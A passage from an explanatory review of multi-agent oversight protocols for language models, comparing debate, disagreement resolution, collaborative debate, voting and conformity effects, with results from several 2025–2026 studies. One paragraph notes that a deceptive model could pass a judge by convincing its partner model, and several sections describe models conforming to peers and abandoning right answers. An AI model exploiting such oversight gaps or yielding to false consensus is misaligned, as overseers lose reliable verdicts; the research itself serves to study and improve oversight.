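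Disagreement resolution lets a model change its mind. Both models first answer independently and explain their reasoning in a few steps. In each of up to five turns, each model reads the other's latest answer and reasoning, lists every concrete conflict with its own, and notes who has the stronger argument on each. It then keeps or changes its answer and reports low, medium or high confidence. The exchange ends early if the models agree. The judge then reads both final positions and gives a verdict, and may overrule the models even if they agree.

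Both models revise at the same time. If one starts a turn with the right answer and the other with a wrong one, the turn can end in four ways:

| | Wrong model switches | Wrong model keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right model keeps its answer | Both are right (true consensus) | They still disagree |
| Right model switches | They swap answers and still disagree | Both are wrong (agreement trap) |

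In a fixed-side debate neither model may move, so they always still disagree at the end and the judge has to choose.

### Scores on contested questions

Jiang and colleagues used 620 contested questions, where exactly one model in a pair was right at first. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The questions came from three multiple-choice sets: GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 disciplines), and Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three for these models. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and the small Gemma-3-4B. On their own, they answered only about a fifth of these questions correctly.

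Two pairs, two judges and three sets of questions gave 12 comparisons. On average, judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with disagreement resolution, 57.0 percent with two independent consultants and 49.2 percent with fixed-side debate. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 comparisons, eight of them by a statistically significant margin. Neither of debate's two wins was significant.

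The averages don't show the large difference between the two pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the percentage for each model's first answers for comparison.

| Models | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Two consultants | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.6 | 64.4 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 35.1 | 64.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 |
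| Both pairs | 35.4 | 64.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |

A supervisor who skipped the exchange and always took the stronger model's first answer would have been right 64.6 percent of the time, more often than with any of the protocols. The supervisor could identify the stronger model just by testing both on questions with known answers. With GPT-4o and Claude, even the independent consultants did better than disagreement resolution. Most of that gap comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where judges scored 57 to 58 percent with the consultants and under 39 percent with disagreement resolution.

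Jiang and colleagues tested whether disagreement resolution works mainly by letting the stronger model win. They drew smaller samples in which each model was right about half the time, so always trusting one of them would score about 50 percent. Disagreement resolution averaged about 59 percent on these samples and debate about 42 percent, and disagreement resolution won 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exchange itself therefore seems to improve accuracy. The exception is again GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, where disagreement resolution scored only 34 to 36 percent.

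### Judges who do worse than a coin

On Humanity's Last Exam, judges scored between 33 and 44 percent after a debate, which is surprisingly low because guessing between a right and a wrong answer would average 50 percent. A preference for the first speaker can't explain this, because Jiang and colleagues ran every debate in both orders and averaged the results. A judge who always believed the first speaker would therefore score exactly 50 percent. These judges must have found the wrong side more convincing. One possible reason is that wrong answers to very hard questions often look right to a model that doesn't know the subject.

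*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a similar problem. Debate made Llama and Gemma judges less accurate when they started out mostly right, and usually more accurate when they started out mostly wrong, so both groups moved towards chance. Gemma judges that started out mostly right often ended up below chance. In one condition, their accuracy fell from 65.7 to 30.5 percent. Gemma's stated confidence stayed above 93 percent throughout. Accuracy also depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Under one set of instructions, Gemma judges that began at 77.0 percent accuracy finished at 94.8 percent with the arguments in one order and 29.3 percent with the order reversed.

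These findings fit earlier evidence that a judge can be too weak to benefit from debate. They also mean that Jiang and colleagues compared the two protocols under conditions where debate does badly. Their debaters were untrained, and unlike those of Khan and colleagues, they wrote only one draft of each argument and had no story to quote from.

### When a false consensus is worth the risk

A simple formula shows when each protocol should win. Let T be the share of exchanges that end in true consensus, F the share that end in an agreement trap, and U the share that end unresolved. Let q be the probability that the judge picks the right side when the models disagree. If the judge always accepts an agreed answer, accuracy under disagreement resolution is

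T + qU.

In a fixed-side debate every exchange ends unresolved, so accuracy is simply q.

Suppose that 60 percent of exchanges end in true consensus (T), 37 percent in an agreement trap (F) and 3 percent unresolved. A judge who tosses a coin is right 60 + 0.5 × 3 = 61.5 percent of the time with disagreement resolution and 50 percent with debate. A judge who picks the right side 70 percent of the time is right 62.1 percent of the time with disagreement resolution and 70 percent with debate. The two protocols are equally accurate when the judge's accuracy, q, equals T / (T + F), the share of agreements that are true. Here that is 60 out of 97, or about 62 percent, and disagreement resolution is better only if the judge is less accurate than that.

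The actual results were close to this example. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the models agreed in 607 exchanges and failed to agree in 12. The judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607. The judge's accuracy implies that more than a third of all exchanges ended in an agreement trap, even though one of the two models started with the right answer in every exchange.

Jiang and colleagues describe their protocol as largely insensitive to the judge. This helps when the judge is poor, but it also means a better judge adds little accuracy. In the example, replacing the coin-tossing judge with one who always judges disagreements correctly would raise accuracy from 61.5 to 63 percent under disagreement resolution, and from 50 to 100 percent in a debate. A judge who accepts every agreement can be right at most 1 − F of the time.

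To test whether better judges do better with debate, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge for the GPT-4o and Claude pair and ranked the three judges by how well they did alone on each set of questions. The weakest judges did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, while the middle and strongest judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points better with debate. This is thin evidence, from three judges and one pair of models, but it points in the direction the formula predicts.

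The formula also treats q as a property of the judge alone, but q depends on what the judge reads too. Better debaters or checkable evidence could raise it. With debate, for instance, Khan and colleagues' judges scored well above the example's break-even point.

### Which answers the models gave up

Resolving disagreements works only if models abandon wrong answers more readily than right ones. Jiang and colleagues counted how often each model kept or changed its answer when it was right and when it was wrong. The following rates are calculated from their counts.

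| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o nearly always switched, and it was almost equally likely to give up a right answer or a wrong one, so the judge could learn almost nothing from its switches about who was right. Claude did only slightly better. GLM and Kimi were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which probably explains why their pair gained so much more from the exchange.

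The models sounded about equally sure whether they were right or wrong, so their stated confidence would have given the judge little help in spotting a bad agreement. Jiang and colleagues scored confidence by the average of (p − Z)², where p is the model's stated confidence and Z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They counted high confidence as 75 percent, medium as 50 and low as 25. A model that always reports high confidence therefore scores 0.0625 on its right answers and 0.5625 on its wrong ones. GLM scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so it must have reported high confidence nearly every time.

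This undermines the paper's main theorem, which states that disagreement resolution beats debate for a weak enough judge, provided that the models' confidence is well calibrated. If neither model's average score exceeds β, both models should end with the right answer at least 1 − 8β of the time. The proof also needs models that never give an answer they consider less likely than not. With the paper's confidence scale, even a model that was always right and always highly confident would score 0.0625, so the theorem would guarantee only 50% accuracy (1 − 8 × 0.0625 = 0.5), no better than a coin toss.

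The actual models averaged between 0.24 and 0.27 across all decisions, about the same as a model that always outputs 50 percent. The guarantee falls to zero at 0.125, so it can't explain why disagreement resolution did well in these experiments, though it does show the right thing to improve.

Changing the instructions made little difference. In one test on GPQA, Jiang and colleagues told one of the models either to seek agreement or to resist it. Neither instruction changed the number of correct verdicts by more than one out of 126. Having a model write up to four drafts and send the most persuasive one changed that number by at most five.

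### Paying for victory, agreement or information

Chen, Niu and colleagues offer a more general argument against competition. Their task is to decide whether another model's response contains an error. Suppose Alice thinks that it does and Bob thinks that it doesn't. They exchange messages, and a judge then decides. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they define three payoffs:

- *Competitive*: Alice receives the probability that the judge finds an error, and Bob receives the probability that the judge finds none.
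- *Consensus-seeking*: both receive the probability that they end up agreeing, whichever answer they agree on.
- *Collaborative*: each receives the amount of information that its message adds about the true answer.

The competitive game is zero-sum, like Irving and colleagues' game, and the consensus-seeking payoff resembles the reward for matching the majority. Chen, Niu and colleagues call their collaborative protocol ColMAD, short for collaborative multi-agent debate.

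The collaborative payoff is I(Y; m | X₀, M), where Y is the true answer, m is the new message, X₀ is the models' initial reasoning and M is everything they have written since. I is mutual information, which measures how much the message reduces uncertainty about Y on average. If the judge starts at even odds, the uncertainty is one bit. A message that justifies 90 percent confidence in whichever answer it supports reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the model that wrote it receives 0.53. A model that only repeats an earlier point receives nothing, however persuasive its message sounds.

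Chen, Niu and colleagues then argue that, with an ideal judge, the protocols rank as follows:

error with collaboration ≤ error with consensus-seeking ≤ error with competition.

They also argue that competition leaves the judge no better off than reading the initial answers and skipping the exchange.

The argument about competition starts from the premise that both debaters say whatever helps their side. If the one who is wrong can argue as convincingly as the one who is right, the judge learns nothing from their messages and does best to ignore them. Neither debater can then gain by saying anything different, so the situation is an equilibrium, which economists call a babbling equilibrium. The concept comes from the theory of cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel founded in 1982 with a model of a sender who can say anything without direct penalty and a receiver who cannot check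 it.

The case against consensus-seeking is that it filters out the points the two models still dispute, which may contain the best evidence about the answer. An ideal judge can never do better with part of a transcript than with all of it. But that comparison assumes a single transcript, and models set up to agree will write different messages from models set up to inform, so it doesn't by itself show which protocol is better.

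### Why the ranking does not settle the matter

The definitions favor cooperation. A game can have several equilibria, some better for the judge than others, and Chen, Niu and colleagues rate competition by its worst equilibrium but collaboration and consensus-seeking by their best. Suppose a competitive game and a collaborative game each had one equilibrium with 10 percent errors and another with 30 percent. The competitive game would be rated at 30 percent and the collaborative game at 10 percent, although they are equally good.

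Babbling equilibria, in which senders reveal nothing, also exist without competition. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) notes that a game with a single sender always has one, and *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) finds the same with one sender or two competing ones. Cooperating models would also have one if they were rewarded whenever the judge was right, because they would have no reason to write useful messages to a judge who ignored every message. ColMAD avoids this only because it rewards information whether or not the judge uses it.

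Competition can rule out babbling when lying is penalized. In *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021), two senders with opposing interests report to a decision maker, and each is penalized for misreporting. If the decision maker ignored them, neither would have any reason to incur the penalty, so both would report truthfully. But then the decision maker would do better to listen, so ignoring them can't be part of an equilibrium.

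Debates about checkable claims look more like this than like cheap talk. A debater who says that a sorting program turns [3, 3, 1] into [1, 3] can expect the judge to run the program. The proof about competition doesn't allow for such checks. It assumes that the debaters' best strategies give the judge no new information, which amounts to denying Irving and colleagues' claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. That claim may well be false for some questions, but the proof is not evidence against it, because it assumes the claim is false from the start. Khan and colleagues' judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, which would not happen if the messages were uninformative.

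### Finding errors in other models' answers

The experiments are a better reason to take ColMAD seriously. Chen, Niu and colleagues used 140 GPT-4 responses for each of three tasks: writing math problems to a specification, checking facts against supplied evidence, and deciding whether a question has an answer. They compared ColMAD with competitive debate and with a consensus-seeking protocol, Du and colleagues' multi-agent discussion. In every pair of debating models, one also acted as the judge.

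They scored the judges mainly by F2. If P is the share of flagged responses that really contain an error, and R is the share of faulty responses that the judge flags, then

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R).

F2 gives more weight to recall (R) than to precision, so a missed error lowers the score more than a false alarm does. The table shows the average F2 over the three tasks for all six pairs, with the judge named first.

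| Models | Better model alone | Collaborative | Consensus-seeking | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 82.20 | 86.29 | 84.99 | 56.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 82.20 | 86.20 | 85.50 | 80.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 82.20 | 79.22 | 75.04 | 34.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 81.70 | 82.20 | 78.58 | 63.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.20 | 82.05 | 79.17 | 24.89 |
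| Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.70 | 84.73 | 81.59 | 57.04 |

Collaboration scored highest of the protocols for all six pairs of models, and it beat the better single model for four of them. A repeat with ten runs per pair left out the DeepSeek pairs. In those runs, collaboration beat the better model by 2.6 and 2.1 points for the two pairs that Chen, Niu and colleagues call comparable in ability. Both pairs consist of GPT-4o-mini and Llama, with the roles swapped. In the same runs, collaboration beat competition by 12 to 37 points but consensus-seeking by only 0.6 to 2.6.

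F2 makes some of these differences look larger than they are. About 62 percent of the responses contain an error, so a detector that flagged every response would have an R of 100 percent, a P of about 62 percent, and an F2 of about 89, which is higher than any average in the table. A protocol can gain a lot of F2 just by making the judge flag more responses.

For GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the published scores imply that the judge flagged about 22 percent of the faulty responses and 16 percent of the sound ones after a competitive debate. After collaboration, it flagged about 86 percent of the faulty responses, but also about 60 percent of the sound ones. About 70 percent of its flags were correct in either case. The judge told faulty responses from sound ones better after collaboration, with a gap of 26 points between the two rates instead of 6, but it was still far from reliable because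 it flagged most of the sound responses.

Another part of the gap comes from when the models debate. In ColMAD, they debate only when their first answers differ, which happened on 25 to 40 percent of the responses. Otherwise, their shared answer is final. In the competitive protocol, they debated every response, so one model often had to defend an answer that neither had given at first. When Chen, Niu and colleagues skipped the debate on uncontested responses in the competitive protocol too, its scores rose but stayed below ColMAD's for every pair of models.

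The researchers also had an independent rater check the models' claims about contested responses against the evidence. ColMAD's transcripts had the largest share of supported claims, and the competitive transcripts had the largest share of contradicted ones. In some competitive debates, models misstated the task's requirements or overemphasized irrelevant points. The consensus-seeking models settled contested responses largely without regard to which answer was correct, much as GPT-4o did in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

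Extra computing power doesn't explain ColMAD's lead. Its transcripts were about 15 percent longer than the competitive ones, but majority voting over repeated answers from both models leveled off at an F2 of about 82, even with 28 calls per question. Differences between the models seem to matter more. When two copies of GPT-4o-mini debated collaboratively, they scored 80.9, slightly less than one copy alone.

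The pattern is less regular on other tasks. Chen, Niu and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on GSM8K. Competition scored 88.4 percent with 4 model calls per question but only 56.4 percent with 16, while collaboration stayed at about 90 percent, the same as Qwen alone. On the much harder problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, collaboration with 16 calls scored 20 percent and Qwen alone scored 13 percent, a difference of two problems out of 30. With 4 calls, competition did better than collaboration.

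### Swapping the judge

If a protocol gives the judge a balanced account of the evidence, the choice of judge should matter less. Chen, Niu and colleagues tested this by swapping the judge between GPT-4o-mini and Llama while the same two models debated. They report that the swap changed ColMAD's average F2 by 0.03 points and the competitive protocol's by 22.88. When averaged over ten runs, the difference between the protocols was smaller but in the same direction, with changes of 0.45 points for ColMAD and 8.94 for the competitive protocol.

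However, GPT-4o-mini and Llama are about equally good at this task, so we can learn little about weak judges from the swap. A more relevant test used two copies of GPT-4o-mini as debaters and replaced the GPT-4o-mini judge with Mistral 7B, a much weaker model. ColMAD's score fell from 80.9 to 74.4, and the competitive protocol's fell from 61.2 to 53.2. Both protocols depended on the judge's ability, and ColMAD lost almost as many points as the competitive protocol.

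In disagreement resolution, the models usually settle the disagreement themselves, so a weaker judge makes little difference. ColMAD keeps the disagreement in the transcript and leaves the decision to the judge. This avoids some agreement traps but gives up much of the protection against a bad judge. With either protocol, trusting the best available model would often have worked about as well.

### Cooperation by instruction

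Only someone who already knows the answer can calculate ColMAD's ideal payoff, and the same problem arises when rewarding a critic for bringing the judge to the true verdict. A developer could train models on questions with known answers and hope that they behave the same way on other questions. Chen, Niu and colleagues suggest training on this payoff as future work, but in their experiments they only prompt the models to cooperate.

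That prompt resembles a debate prompt more than the theory suggests, because it still assigns each model an answer to defend. It also tells the model to find tests that could settle the question and apply them to both sides, support its claims with quotes that software can check, acknowledge the opponent's best point, and name a weakness in its own argument. Removing the quotes, the confidence estimates and the self-criticism lowered average F2 only from 86.2 to 85.6. The shortened prompt consisted mostly of the instruction to seek the truth and the rule about skipping uncontested responses.

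Neither paper trains its models on the payoffs, so a model is neither penalized when the judge rules against it nor rewarded for being informative. The experiments therefore compare how models behave when told to compete or to cooperate. They are good evidence for prompting existing models, which are mostly trained to be helpful and may be better at cooperating than at arguing a side. They are much weaker evidence about what either game would produce if models had learned to play it well.

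Elasky and colleagues plan to combine the two protocols in training. A proposer and a critic would compete for reward when they disagree, receive nothing when they agree on a right answer, and both lose reward when they agree on a wrong one. This would directly discourage agreement traps, but it too requires knowing the right answer. They earlier abandoned a version with two proposers, each rewarded only for the quality of its own final answer, because neither had any incentive to engage with the other's arguments.

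Jiang and colleagues assume that the models argue in good faith, and they acknowledge that both debate and disagreement resolution are vulnerable if the models don't. In a debate, a deceptive model has to convince the judge while facing an opponent with a reason to expose it. In disagreement resolution, it mainly has to convince the other model, since the judge accepted 605 of the 607 agreements.

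## Premature consensus when models merge their answers

Models can agree on a wrong answer without any of them being deceptive. In a multi-agent discussion, a model that was right at the start may switch to the others' answer before the evidence settles the question. The agreement traps in Jiang and colleagues' experiments are examples of this premature consensus between two models. With a larger group, a simple alternative to discussion is to collect the models' first answers and take a vote.

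### Why discussion may add nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proved that under certain conditions, discussion leaves each model's expected belief in the right answer unchanged. In the paper's mathematical model, each participant gives every possible answer a weight and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the participant adds 1 to an answer's weight for every participant that gave that answer, including itself.

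Suppose five copies of a model each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a 60 percent chance of answering correctly. Each copy then adds 1 to an answer's weight for every copy that gave it. If three of the five first answers are right, the weights become 6 and 4, and the belief in the right answer stays at 60 percent. If four are right, it rises to 70 percent, and if two are right, it falls to 50 percent. Since three of the five are right on average, the expected belief after the round is still 60 percent. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale.

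The theorem's symmetry condition requires that the models whose answers a participant receives have, on average, exactly the same belief in the right answer as the participant. Copies of one model that all receive one another's answers meet this condition. When a weak model exchanges answers with stronger ones, the condition fails, and the weak model's belief in the right answer tends to rise while the stronger models' belief tends to fall.

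The theorem also assumes that participants count answers and ignore the reasons for them. But a model that is told a sorting program fails on [3, 3, 1] can check that case and change its answer based on what it finds. Discussion can therefore still be useful, but the theorem shows that it raises average accuracy only if something makes right answers more influential than wrong ones.

Voting can improve accuracy without such influence when right answers are more common than wrong ones. If five models are each right 60 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68 percent of the time. With 101 such models, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time.

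Choi and colleagues gave seven benchmarks to five copies of a small model and compared a vote on the copies' first answers with several forms of discussion. With Qwen2.5-7B, one copy averaged 72.1 percent, the best form of discussion 73.8 percent and the vote 76.9 percent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4 percent. Much of the gap between discussion and voting for Qwen came from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99 percent. On some of the other benchmarks, discussion did as well as voting or slightly better.

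The researchers then made right answers more influential by locking them in for the remaining rounds once a copy of Qwen gave them. After five rounds, average accuracy was about 83 percent, compared with about 71 percent without locking. This exaggerates what better discussion could achieve, since copies also kept right answers they reached by luck, and nobody can lock in right answers without already knowing them. In two practical versions, copies favored the majority's answer from the previous round. Both improved on ordinary discussion, but their average accuracy was slightly below that of a plain vote.

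### Copying until everyone agrees

A simplified example shows what a group of models can lose by talking until they agree. Suppose three of five models have the right answer to a yes-or-no question, so a majority vote now would be right. The models don't vote. Instead, one model chosen at random copies the answer of another chosen at random, and this repeats until all five agree.

At the first step, the chance that a wrong model copies a right one is 2/5 × 3/4, or 3 in 10, and the chance that a right model copies a wrong one is 3/5 × 2/4, also 3 in 10. The two chances are equal at every other split too, so the expected number of right models stays at three. But the process can end only with five right models or none, so for the average to be three, it must end with five right models 60 percent of the time. The other 40 percent of the time, all five models end up wrong, even though a majority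 vote before any copying would have given the right answer.

Copying has one advantage over voting, because it sometimes lets a correct minority prevail. If two of the five models are right, a vote always fails, while copying produces the right answer 40 percent of the time. Which method is more accurate overall depends on how good the models are. If each is independently right 60 percent of the time, voting is right 68 percent of the time and copying 60 percent. If each is right 40 percent of the time, voting drops to 32 percent and copying to 40 percent.

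Real models seem to follow majorities more closely than random copying would. In one experiment from *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the answers of four peers and controlled how many were right. GPT-4o was right 14.0 percent of the time with one correct peer, 61.2 percent with two and 89.2 percent with three. Copying one of the four at random would have made it right 25, 50 and 75 percent of the time, so a lone correct peer had less influence than its share of the group.

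### How a slight lean becomes a consensus

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapted a physical model of magnets to describe this pull towards the majority. Let m measure how far a group leans towards one of two answers, from −1 (all for the first) through 0 (an even split) to 1 (all for the second). Leaving out random variation, the lean in the next round is

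m(t+1) = tanh((λz·m(t) + h)/T),

where λ is each model's tendency to conform, z is the number of others it reads, h is any preference it already has, and T is its temperature setting. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

Whether a small majority grows or shrinks depends mainly on λz/T. Suppose h is zero and the group starts split 55 to 45 percent, so m is 0.1. If λz/T is 2, the split grows to about 97 to 3 in five rounds. If λz/T is 0.5, the majority's lead shrinks by at least half each round and the group returns to an even split. The tipping point is 1, but random variation blurs it in groups of three to ten models, so consensus becomes gradually more likely as λz/T rises.

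Okawa tested the prediction on choices with no right answer, such as picking one of two neutral symbols or deciding whether Jane or John should get a management task. At low temperatures, a slight initial preference quickly became nearly unanimous. In a more realistic test, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano recommended investments, and a modest initial preference for American stocks became a consensus within a round or two. Copies of GPT-3.5 that compared pairs of answers converged on favoring those written by GPT-3.5, which made them agree less with human raters.

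Since models agreed strongly even when there was no correct answer, agreement reached through discussion is weak evidence that an answer is true. If the models initially leaned towards the truth, discussion would strengthen that lean too, but a vote on their first answers would already have been right.

### Right answers lost in discussion

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested all ten groups of three that can be formed from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with repeats allowed. Each group voted on its answers before and after two rounds of discussion. All ten groups did worse after discussion on CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Seven did worse on MMLU, and four did worse on the math problems of GSM8K. Many of the changes were small, but the accuracy of the group with one Llama and two Mistral models fell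 from 40.0 to 28.0 percent on MMLU.

More models switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right, partly because models that start out mostly right have more right answers to abandon than wrong ones to correct. Models were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model shared it, which is more telling than the overall imbalance.

Wynn and colleagues tested whether the models were just being agreeable by telling each one that it would receive 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximize its total. The idea came from political science, where paying people for correct answers reduces partisan bias in what they report as fact. The instruction did not significantly reduce switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases such switches became more common. The models received no actual reward, so the experiment does not show what training on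 one would do. The result also suggests that a model can abandon a right answer even while following an instruction to be correct, if it treats the others' agreement as evidence.

Comparing discussion with a vote doesn't show whether the harm comes from the other models' influence or from revising at all. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested these separately. Ten copies of a small model answered over three rounds, followed by a vote, under three conditions. In discussion, each copy read the reasoning of the other nine. In the second condition, each revised its answer alone. In the third, each read reasoning about unrelated problems, to check whether extra text alone caused harm. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. MMLU-Hard consists of five difficult MMLU subjects.

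| Model and benchmark | One copy, one attempt | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-hard | 25.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-hard | 24.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-hard | 19.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 45.0 |

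Discussion scored lower than revising alone in every row, though the difference was not significant for Llama, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Much of Ministral's sharp drop on GSM-hard came from having to work through a long prompt, since unrelated reasoning alone lowered its score by 17 points. The others' answers to the same problem lowered it by another 11.

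After Ministral's discussions on GSM-hard, at least one of the ten copies had the right answer 53.0 percent of the time, but the vote picked it only 20.7 percent of the time. Bertalanič and Fortuna report such gaps for all the models. These gaps mean less on multiple-choice questions, because ten copies guessing at random among four options would include the right answer 94 percent of the time. Luck is a poor explanation on GSM-hard, where the answer can be any whole number, so the groups probably outvoted copies that had solved the problem.

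### Self-doubt, pressure and persuasion

Agreement can also mean that a model has learned something. To tell learning from conformity, Hao and colleagues put 4,900 questions from MMLU Pro to five copies of GPT-4o and studied the ones on which the copies disagreed. Each copy reconsidered its answer under three separate conditions, with no new information, with the other copies' answers, and with both their answers and their reasoning.

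When copies of the model reconsidered their answers with nothing new to read, they still changed 37 percent of them. Counting every change after a discussion as conformity would therefore greatly overstate the copies' influence on each other. Of the answers that stayed the same on reconsideration, 29.3 percent changed to another copy's answer when the copies could see only each other's answers, which suggests pressure. Another 487 changed only when the copies could also see the reasoning, which suggests persuasion.

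| What prompted the change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing others' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Reading others' reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

In these counts, persuasion doesn't appear to favor the truth more than pressure does. The comparison is imperfect because the last row contains only copies that had already resisted the bare answers.

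The evidence that copies learn from each other is stronger after accounting for whether they had a correct peer to learn from. About half of the copies that were wrong and had stuck to their answer when reconsidering alone had no such peer. Hao and colleagues therefore compared wrong copies that had at least one correct peer with right copies that had similar support from the others. The wrong copies adopted a right answer more often (33.1 percent of the time) than the right copies adopted a wrong one (about 24.4 percent). With reasoning visible, the figures were 40.4 and 32.1 percent.

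However, this did not help the group. Across all 4,900 questions, the copies' vote was right 76.2 percent of the time on their first answers and 77.35 percent of the time after they reconsidered, whether they did so alone or after reading one another's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning corrected the vote on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57 percent more tokens.

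Persuasive reasons can also make models more likely to adopt a wrong answer. In another test, Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o a wrong answer from a single peer, using questions on which it had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the bare answer 64.4 percent of the time. The rate rose to 78.2 percent when the peer added generic text that did nothing to solve the problem, and to 87.0 percent when the peer gave a plausible false argument about the specific question. Two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus, were harder to mislead on the same questions. Generic text misled them no more often than a bare assertion that the answer was correct, but the specific false argument did, raising adoption to 37.2 and 54.4 percent.

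In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) varied debaters' deference by instructing them, on a scale from 1 to 8, to think independently (troublemakers) or keep the peace (peacemakers). The debates were multi-agent discussions, sometimes with a judge added. Pairs did worst when both were peacemakers. Two copies of Qwen3-32B scored between 82.0 and 83.9 percent on CommonsenseQA, depending on the instructions. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers and troublemakers, although a pair of Qwen and Llama models did best on this benchmark when both were troublemakers. Neither pair reached the 85.5 percent that Qwen scored alone.

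They also had GPT-5-mini rate how much each debater echoed the others. These ratings correlated strongly (0.90) with how often debaters abandoned right answers, but this is less impressive than it looks because they had instructed GPT-5-mini to look for debaters that changed their answers to match others. The correlation was weaker for judges (0.64), and telling a judge to be more or less deferential made little difference to accuracy.

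### Models that yield but keep the premise

When a model gives up a right answer, it may still be doing the reasoning that led there. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for signs of this inside four open models. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia (the step is Spain and the answer is Madrid). A model first answered correctly by itself. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again.

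Models switched to their peers' answer at rates ranging from 8 percent for Qwen3.5-4B to 90 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. To see what a model was computing as it switched, Ni and Zou translated its internal activity into the words it was closest to producing. They measured how often the unstated step ranked among the top 100 words, then subtracted the same figure for an unrelated place. The difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 24 for Gemma-4-E4B, 22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 3 for Llama.

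The models may simply have worked backwards from their own earlier answer, which was still in the prompt, so Ni and Zou hid that answer and repeated the test. The unstated step was still detectable in all four models when they gave in, including Llama, at 25 to 43 points. Artificially strengthening the step in the models' internal activity sometimes restored the original answer in the two Qwen models, but not in Gemma or Llama.

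The experiment can't establish that a model privately believes its first answer. A model can represent Spain because the question is about Spain, without taking Madrid to be the answer. If it then answers Rome, it is untruthful, but it is dishonest only if it believed the answer was Madrid. The experiment does show that five models giving the same answer need not have reached it by the same reasoning, so counting the models that agree can overstate the support for an answer.

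Voting based on the models' internal activity does not yet work better than ordinary voting, either. When copies of each model discussed questions freely, it was less accurate than an ordinary vote after the first round of discussion for all four models.

### Independent first answers and different models

The easiest safeguard is to have each model answer before it sees the others' answers, and to save those first answers. Most forms of discussion already begin this way but then overwrite the first answers. A developer who saves them can take a vote and check whether discussion does better. In most of the experiments by Choi and colleagues and by Wynn and colleagues, it did not. A vote requires answers that can be matched with one another, and it can't help when most of the models make the same mistake.

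Showing a model its own first answer during the discussion is a less reliable safeguard. When Ni and Zou hid that answer, Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89 percent of questions instead of 8, and the larger Qwen and Gemma also gave in more often. But Llama gave in less often, on 71 percent instead of 90.

Mixing different models makes shared errors less likely, and some mixed groups did improve by talking. Wynn and colleagues' group with one model of each kind rose from 57.8 to 63.4 percent on MMLU and from 86.8 to 90.2 percent on GSM8K. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6 and 93.2 percent, so anyone who knew it was the best model would have done better to ask only that one. In Yao and colleagues' more favorable results, two copies of Qwen3-32B and one Llama 3.3 70B reached 73.0 percent on MMLU Pro, compared with 66.5 percent for Qwen alone. Three copies of Qwen reached 72.1 percent, so most of the gain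 came from having three participants rather than from mixing models.

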